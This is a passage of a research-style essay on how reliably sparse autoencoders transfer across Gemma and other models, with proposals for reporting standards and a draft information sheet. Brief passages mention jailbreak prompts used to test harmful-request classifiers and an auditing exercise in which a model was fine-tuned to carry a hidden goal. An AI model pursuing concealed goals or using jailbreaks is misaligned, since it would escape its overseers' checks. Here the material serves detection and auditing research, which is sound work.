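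Loss can be a strange measure of how well a base-model SAE works on a chat model. Splicing in the SAE sometimes lowered the chat model's loss on users' prompts, as opposed to its own replies. Chat training doesn't teach a model to predict what users will write, so the SAE's errors may push it back towards the base model, which does predict such text.

*Llama Scope* reports a similar test on about 4,000 real chat histories. At layer 15, splicing in the wider SAE raised the loss by 0.162 on the base model and 0.090 on the chat model, at the same L0. The Fudan group warns that this doesn't mean the SAE suits the chat model better, because predictions on chat text may be less sensitive to errors.

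These results are good evidence that the dictionary still reconstructs most of what the chat model uses, but they don't show that each latent keeps its meaning, which is closer to what a commutability test would check. A group that finds an "insult" latent in the base model should therefore test it again on the chat model's own text, especially since chat training often targets insulting language.

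Gallifant and colleagues also applied Gemma SAEs to PaliGemma 2, a related model that processes images as well as text. Latents from these text-trained SAEs were still useful for classifying photographs, including pictures of flowers and Indian food. The researchers call this result preliminary.

### Using an SAE on a compressed model

Companies often compress models to make them cheaper to run. Gupte and colleagues tested pruning, a compression method that sets some of a model's weights to zero. They removed 50% of the weights in the attention and MLP matrices of Gemma 2 2B, choosing weights that were small or that usually received weak inputs. They then compared the original Gemma Scope SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned model, and with copies of the originals with 25% of their own weights removed. The table gives the share of variance that each SAE explained at layer 12.

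| Site | Original SAE | Original SAE with 25% of weights removed | Newly trained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 80.2% | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| MLP | 63.1% | 63.3% | 75.0% |
| Residual stream | 86.7% | 86.7% | 88.3% |

The original residual-stream SAE was nearly as good as the new one by this measure, and splicing it into the pruned model raised the loss less, by 0.109 compared with 0.172. On RAVEL, the fact-editing test, the original averaged 0.70 over six kinds of fact and the new SAE averaged 0.67. The new SAE did better than the original on facts about cities but worse on facts about Nobel laureates.

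The MLP results are less reliable. The loss table lists the pruned model's loss without any SAE as about 5.06 in the column for the original MLP SAE, but 3.125 in the other columns. These numbers should be the same, so the original SAE seems to have been measured under different conditions. Gupte and colleagues also trained their new SAEs on the Pile, believing Google had done the same, so some of the differences may come from the training text rather than pruning.

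Their main practical conclusion, that users may not need to train a new SAE for every pruned model, still seems reasonable for the residual stream at this layer. They leave quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits and is another common way to compress a model, to future work.

### Using an SAE to measure fine-tuning

Some researchers deliberately apply a fixed SAE to a changed model to see what changed. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained four copies of the 1B chat version of Gemma 3, each on a different task: logical inference, arithmetic problems, refusing harmful requests, or calling software tools. Chopra then ran the same text through the original model and each trained copy, and compared their raw activations and their Gemma Scope 2 latents.

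The raw activations barely changed direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 or higher in every test. The latents changed much more, especially at layer 22, where their similarity fell to 0.557 after training on logical inference. Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a substantial change in what the model represents.

The SAE itself could account for part of this contrast, because a small change in an activation can move a latent across its threshold. In the small example near the start, the activation was $(2, 2, 1)$ and latent 3 was off because its encoder output of 0.4 was below its threshold of 0.5. If the activation changes to $(2.2, 1.9, 1)$, the output rises to 0.62 and latent 3 switches on. This change rotates the activation by only about 4 degrees, but it rotates the list of latent strengths by about 12 degrees. Comparing fine-tuning with random changes of the same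 size would help show how much of the drop comes from thresholds.

Width changed one of Chopra's other results. To see which latents fine-tuning affects, Chopra pushed the original activations along the main directions of change and recorded which latents switched on or off. A language model then sorted their labels into groups, including one for content unrelated to the training. At layer 22, the unrelated share varied with the width of the SAE:

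| Training task | 16k | 65k | 262k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 42.5% | 26.0% | 12.0% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 40.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Arithmetic | 36.7% | 33.3% | 15.0% |
| Logical inference | 30.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% |

A group using the narrowest SAE would report that about four in ten of the latents affected by tool-calling training were unrelated to the task, while a group using the widest would report about one in eight. Chopra suggests that wider SAEs separate concepts more cleanly and uses the 262k results in the main text. But the samples are small. For refusing harmful requests, each percentage comes from ten latents, so one latent changes it by ten points. At layer 7, the shares showed no consistent trend with width. All of these percentages also depend on labels that may be wrong.

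Another finding depends on how the study counts latents. Chopra reports that safety training affected 30 latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, and takes this as evidence that safety training acts unusually early in the model. But the method keeps the ten most affected latents for each direction of change that it flags as an outlier. It flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so the totals had to be 30 and 10. They reflect how many directions passed the cut-off of 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, not how many latents changed. Another group could use the same SAEs with a different cut-off and find no such difference between the layers.

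### Other model families and closed models

An SAE trained on one model family can't be used directly on another. The activations may have a different number of values, and even if the number is the same, the coordinates have no shared meaning. A group that finds a toxic-language latent in Gemma would have to search Llama Scope or Qwen-Scope for a counterpart, then compare the two latents on the same text to see if they respond to the same passages. The group would also have to choose a layer, width and L0 again, and the suites don't offer matching options.

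The Fudan group cites a 2024 study suggesting that SAE features are more alike across model designs than neurons are, which gives some reason to expect features to have counterparts in other models. However, the results on single-token latents show that a finding may not carry over even between two generations of Gemma. With Google's SAEs, the effect was significant in every layer of Gemma 2 2B but in only about a third of the layers of Gemma 3 1B. With the BatchTopK SAEs, it appeared in 72% of Gemma 3 1B's layers, so the difference probably comes from both the models and the SAEs.

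Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, but outsiders can't obtain those models' activations, so they couldn't run the SAEs even if the companies published the SAE weights. Lieberum and colleagues give this as one reason for choosing open models. Users can form hypotheses about a closed model from results on Gemma, but only the company that owns the closed model can test them directly.

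Outsiders can still test predictions about a closed model's behaviour. Gallifant and colleagues investigated whether smaller models could predict when larger ones would answer correctly. This requires the larger model's answers but not its activations, so someone could try it with a closed model. But a successful prediction might only mean that the same questions are hard for both models, so it wouldn't show that they share any particular latent.

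## What would have to be added, and is it worth adding?

Both hypothetical groups in the toxic-language study could defend every choice they made, but readers would still struggle to compare their results. Researchers have proposed several additions that would help. They range in effort from writing a few lines in a methods section to training the same SAE about twenty times.

### Making label scores comparable

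Van der Ben and colleagues, who found that label scores depend heavily on how researchers produce them, propose a Stability Check. Researchers repeat an evaluation several times and change only one factor, by default the random draw of example passages. They then calculate the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares how much scores differ between latents with how much one latent's score moves between repeats:

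$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

An ICC of 1 means every latent gets the same score each time. Below 0.5, more than half of the variance comes from scores changing between repeats, and the evaluation fails the check. All four scoring methods in the study fail when the draw changes. The highest ICC was 0.35, for fuzzing on Pythia, and half the values were slightly below zero.

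The check also covers rankings. Researchers list the best-scoring latents from two repeats and divide the number in both lists by the number in at least one. The lift, which is this fraction divided by the value expected by chance, has to be at least 2. This threshold is lenient, because two random lists of ten from 250 latents share 0.4 latents on average. Two repeats that share just one latent therefore have a lift of about 2.5, even though nine of the ten latents have changed. Someone choosing latents to study would want a much higher value. Van der Ben and colleagues describe passing as a minimum condition for comparing papers, not as proof that the scores measure the right thing.

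The Minimum Reporting Checklist has five items: the text collection, how many example passages the researchers used and how they chose them, the number of draws, the labelling model and its version, and at least one stability figure. With these details, readers could at least tell when two label scores aren't comparable. But the list leaves out the model that does the scoring and the wording of the label, which had a large effect on fuzzing scores. For public suites, it would also need to include the exact SAE file.

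*Criterion M5*, part of an online framework called Mechanistic Validity, requires researchers to compare each score they report with at least one published result for the same task and model, or to say that none exists. Its example is a score of 0.48 on a test of subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, where published results range from 0.40 to 0.60. The framework's *Reference* section has room for a re-measured value beside each published one, so readers can check the original figure.

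The framework calls this calibration, but metrologists would call it something closer to harmonization, because it compares results with other people's results rather than with a known value. A sparse probing accuracy of 75% could fall within a published range and still be no better than that of an SAE with random weights. One entry in the framework's table lists a random score next to the published ones. The rule would be much more useful if every SAE metric came with a random score.

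### Reliability figures for single latents

A visitor to a latent's page would still not know whether that latent would reappear in another training run. The suite could publish how often each latent reappears across runs, but a reasonably precise estimate takes about 20 runs.

A result from Gerasimov and colleagues suggests a screening method that would take less compute. They trained a simple classifier to recognize unstable latents from their decoder directions alone, and it worked almost as well on a run it hadn't seen. Its F1 was about 0.67 to 0.73, depending on the definition of "unstable". A publisher could therefore measure reappearance in one set of runs and use a classifier to flag doubtful latents in later ones. Many of the flags would be wrong at that F1, so a flag would only be a reason to look more closely. The result also comes from GPT-2, and the same classifier may not work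 on Gemma.

Publishers could instead release a dictionary built from latents that recur across seeds, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for GPT-2. A modest number of source runs was enough, and the resulting SAE stayed competitive with an ordinary one on SAEBench. But some latents drifted towards less stable directions during further training, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction, so filtering them out may remove a real part of the model's activity. As with Goodfire's edited files, a failed search in a filtered dictionary would be hard to interpret unless the publisher also released the rejected latents.

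### Known answers and blind tests

All the true features of synthetic data are known, so a publisher could run its training recipe on a fixed, numbered synthetic dataset and report how many of the known directions the SAE recovered. This would calibrate the recipe against a known standard and show whether it reconstructs activations well using the wrong directions.

Results on artificial data may not carry over to real data, a problem known as commutability. They depend heavily on how the artificial data is designed, so a publisher would need several datasets built on different assumptions. If a recipe did well on all of them, that would be fairly good, though indirect, evidence that it works on real data.

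Metrologists also test how well laboratories agree. NIST sometimes sends a Research Grade Test Material to many laboratories and uses their results to decide whether the material is fit for its purpose. Interpretability researchers could run a similar test with SAEs. An organizer might pick 100 latents from one file, remove their labels and send them to six groups along with the same text. Each group would report what it thinks each latent represents and how removing it changes the model's output. The spread in their answers would show how much a typical finding depends on who did the analysis, which none of the other proposals measures. The organizer could also include some latents with shuffled directions, or some from a model with random weights, to check whether the groups notice them.

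The closest precedent may be an exercise described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Because there was a correct answer, researchers could check whether a team had succeeded. A blind comparison of latents usually wouldn't have a correct answer, except for the planted ones, but it would show whether several groups using the same technique reach the same conclusion.

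### A draft information sheet

NIST supplies a Reference Material Information Sheet with materials that have no certified values. The sheet contains the technical information users need and names the officer who authorized it. NIST lists several uses for these materials, including bringing different methods into agreement, checking the precision of one method, and checking that a process stays stable. An SAE could be used in all three ways.

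The table is a draft of such a sheet for the canonical layer-20 SAE with 131,072 latents from the base version of Gemma 2 9B. The symbolic-matching study used this file.

| Field | Published | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Residual stream, layer 20, width 131k, L0 114, in Google's *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res* repository | A commit hash as part of the name |
| Description | JumpReLU; 8 billion training tokens; learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ | The seed and the order of the data |
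| Training text | Same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining data | A list of sources |
| Intended use | Canonical SAEs are "reasonably useful for most tasks" | A specific purpose, and a test showing that the SAE is good enough for it |
| Instructions | Loads by name through SAELens | A required library version and numerical precision |
| L0 | 114 | An uncertainty that covers other kinds of text |
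| Reconstruction | FVU and rise in loss, which the Gemma Scope paper reports across the suite | The same kind of uncertainty |
| Labels | On Neuronpedia | Scores from repeated draws |
| Reappearance rates | None | A rate for every latent |
| Use on the chat model | Base-model SAEs raise the loss only slightly more than dedicated ones | Evidence that individual latents keep their meaning |
| Changes | Google deleted other SAEs from the same folder around the start of 2025 | A period of validity |
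| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 | |
| Authorized by | | A named person who handles corrections |

The published details are scattered across a paper, a file repository, a software library's list and a website, so even an incomplete sheet would save users time. Some gaps would be easy to fill. Google could publish the seed and the commit hash in a few minutes if it kept the records. Anyone with enough computing power to run the model could measure L0 and FVU on several public text collections and report the spread. NIST allows other organizations to write the contents of its sheets, and an outside group could write most of this one too.

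Only Google can describe the training text, and the lack of a description has already limited one study. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched Gemma Scope latents to topics on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and got better matches when they left out topics with few posts. This may be because the SAEs had learned common topics better, but the researchers could only speculate, because Google hasn't disclosed whether the training text included Stack Exchange.

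Reappearance rates would be by far the most expensive entry. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and this SAE has about 0.94 billion parameters. One run therefore takes about

$$6 \times (0.94 \times 10^9) \times (8 \times 10^9) \approx 4.5 \times 10^{19}$$

operations, and nineteen more runs would take about $8.6 \times 10^{20}$. The whole suite used more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, or over $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Measuring the latents of this one SAE would thus cost a little over 1% as much as the suite did, not counting the cost of collecting the activations again. That seems affordable for a few heavily used SAEs. Repeating it for all 2,000 would cost about nineteen times as much as the original suite.

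### How SAEs compare with simpler methods

This effort makes sense only if SAEs are useful enough to be worth measuring well. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, most of whom had worked on Gemma Scope, tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting prompts in which a user wants help causing harm.

They trained classifiers on harmful and harmless requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, adding jailbreaks to some of the harmful ones. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. The test prompts also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. The researchers expected SAEs to do well because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the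 training data.

Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents did well on new prompts like those in the training set but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on real chats closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations. The SAE had therefore probably discarded some of the relevant information, so the choice of latents was not the only problem.

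SAEs did help reveal formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. A classifier could have used these differences to separate the examples without detecting harmfulness. Smith and colleagues removed them before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probes too, and they concede that this put SAEs at a slight disadvantage in the test.

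Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could detect such accidental patterns about as well. They also tested whether SAE probes add anything to a collection of ordinary classifiers. SAE probes won on some datasets, but no combination that included them consistently beat the best combinations of ordinary methods. In *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, the researchers write that promising early results misled them several times, then disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline. A rule like Criterion M5 wouldn't prevent this mistake, because any published baseline satisfies it, even a weak one.

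SAEs also did badly at steering in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). In this test, a model has to follow an instruction while working a given concept into its answer. A judge model rates the answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Several simple methods beat SAEs, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

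Jørgensen and Hansen's study is a partial rebuttal. They replaced Neuronpedia's labels with the tags that Stack Exchange users give their posts. For example, a latent could get the tag "baseball" if it was active on many posts with that tag and few without it. After filtering for latents with more influence on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches from each forum and chose a separate steering strength for each latent. The chosen latents steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, on several forums, but prompting still did better.

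Several things changed at once, so it is hard to say how much the labels contributed to the improvement. The chosen latents steered better than random ones even with their original labels, so selection mattered. The new labels were also simpler, which raised the scores for prompting too. But simpler labels alone wouldn't explain why steering almost caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept. At least some of the poor result in AxBench seems to reflect which latents the test used and their Neuronpedia labels, as well as what SAEs can do.

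### Two laboratories change course

After their probing experiments and similar results elsewhere, Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They thought the field had invested too much in SAEs, but expected them to remain helpful for investigating strange behaviour in models. They said they couldn't tell which of the flaws were fundamental and which might be fixable.

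*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is more critical of how the team worked. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged its progress by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, without knowing what a lower error would allow anyone to do. It now recommends SAEs for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and a dataset and simpler tools for answering a specific question. This is awkward for the information sheet, because L0 and reconstruction error are the easiest values to certify and also the ones the team regrets relying on.

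In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was giving more weight to work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team had previously aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. One reason for the change is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading their output.

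This is weaker evidence against SAEs than the DeepMind results, because Lindsey's reasons mostly concern what Anthropic needs, not how well SAEs performed on a test. Anthropic also continued some SAE research. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) include turn-averaged SAEs, a new variant from its fellows programme. Even so, if large laboratories move staff to other work, fewer people will be available to maintain suites or to write and test common rules.

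### Is it too early for rules?

SAE training has changed so quickly that an early standard would soon have been outdated. A standard written at the start of 2024 would probably have required a ReLU and an L1 penalty, and better methods appeared within months. Google also changed its own recipe for chat models after Smith and colleagues got better probing results by training on the model's responses. If a standard had required the 2024 recipe, other groups might still be using a method that its creators had replaced. If Cammarata is right that researchers can study a network's neurons directly, they may not need SAEs at all for some purposes.

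Rules can also encourage people to improve the wrong thing. Suppose a journal required an ICC of at least 0.5 for label scores. A group could raise its ICC by using the same example passages in every repeat, which would make the scores more stable but no more accurate.

These objections are strongest against rules on how to train an SAE or what score counts as good, and much weaker against a requirement to report the exact file, the text, the cut-off for counting a latent as active and the number of draws. This requirement doesn't favour any design, and researchers could apply most of it to transcoders or single neurons too. The FBI's rule on DNA thresholds likewise lets each laboratory set its own number.

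Waiting also has a downside. Van der Ben and colleagues argue that researchers need reliable metrics before they can settle whether SAEs are useful, and the dispute over steering supports their argument. AxBench and Jørgensen and Hansen's study both used Gemma Scope but give quite different impressions of how well SAEs can steer. Readers of AxBench had no stability figures to indicate that other labels or a different selection of latents might change the result.

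The argument is weaker for probing. Accuracy on a held-out test set is a well-understood measure, and Smith and colleagues' classifiers didn't depend on feature labels, so more reliable label scores would not have closed the gap with linear probes.

Shared suites made much of this criticism possible. AxBench reported poor steering with SAEs that many people were already using, so supporters couldn't easily blame a badly trained private copy, and Jørgensen and Hansen could reopen the question without training an SAE. The choice of default still affected which SAEs were tested. AxBench used SAEs with a higher L0 because Neuronpedia had already labelled them. Jørgensen and Hansen used much sparser ones, with an L0 of about 10, then checked the denser ones and found little difference. An information sheet would have made AxBench's choice easier to see, though it wouldn't have changed the result.

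The additions that take little work seem worth making now: an information sheet for each canonical SAE, the reporting checklist with its gaps filled, random baselines beside every score, and one small blind comparison between laboratories. They would be useful even if the negative results hold up, because researchers need the same information to show that a method fails. Measuring reappearance rates makes sense for the few SAEs that many papers use. A detailed rule for training SAEs is much harder to justify until SAEs consistently beat simpler methods on a task people care about.
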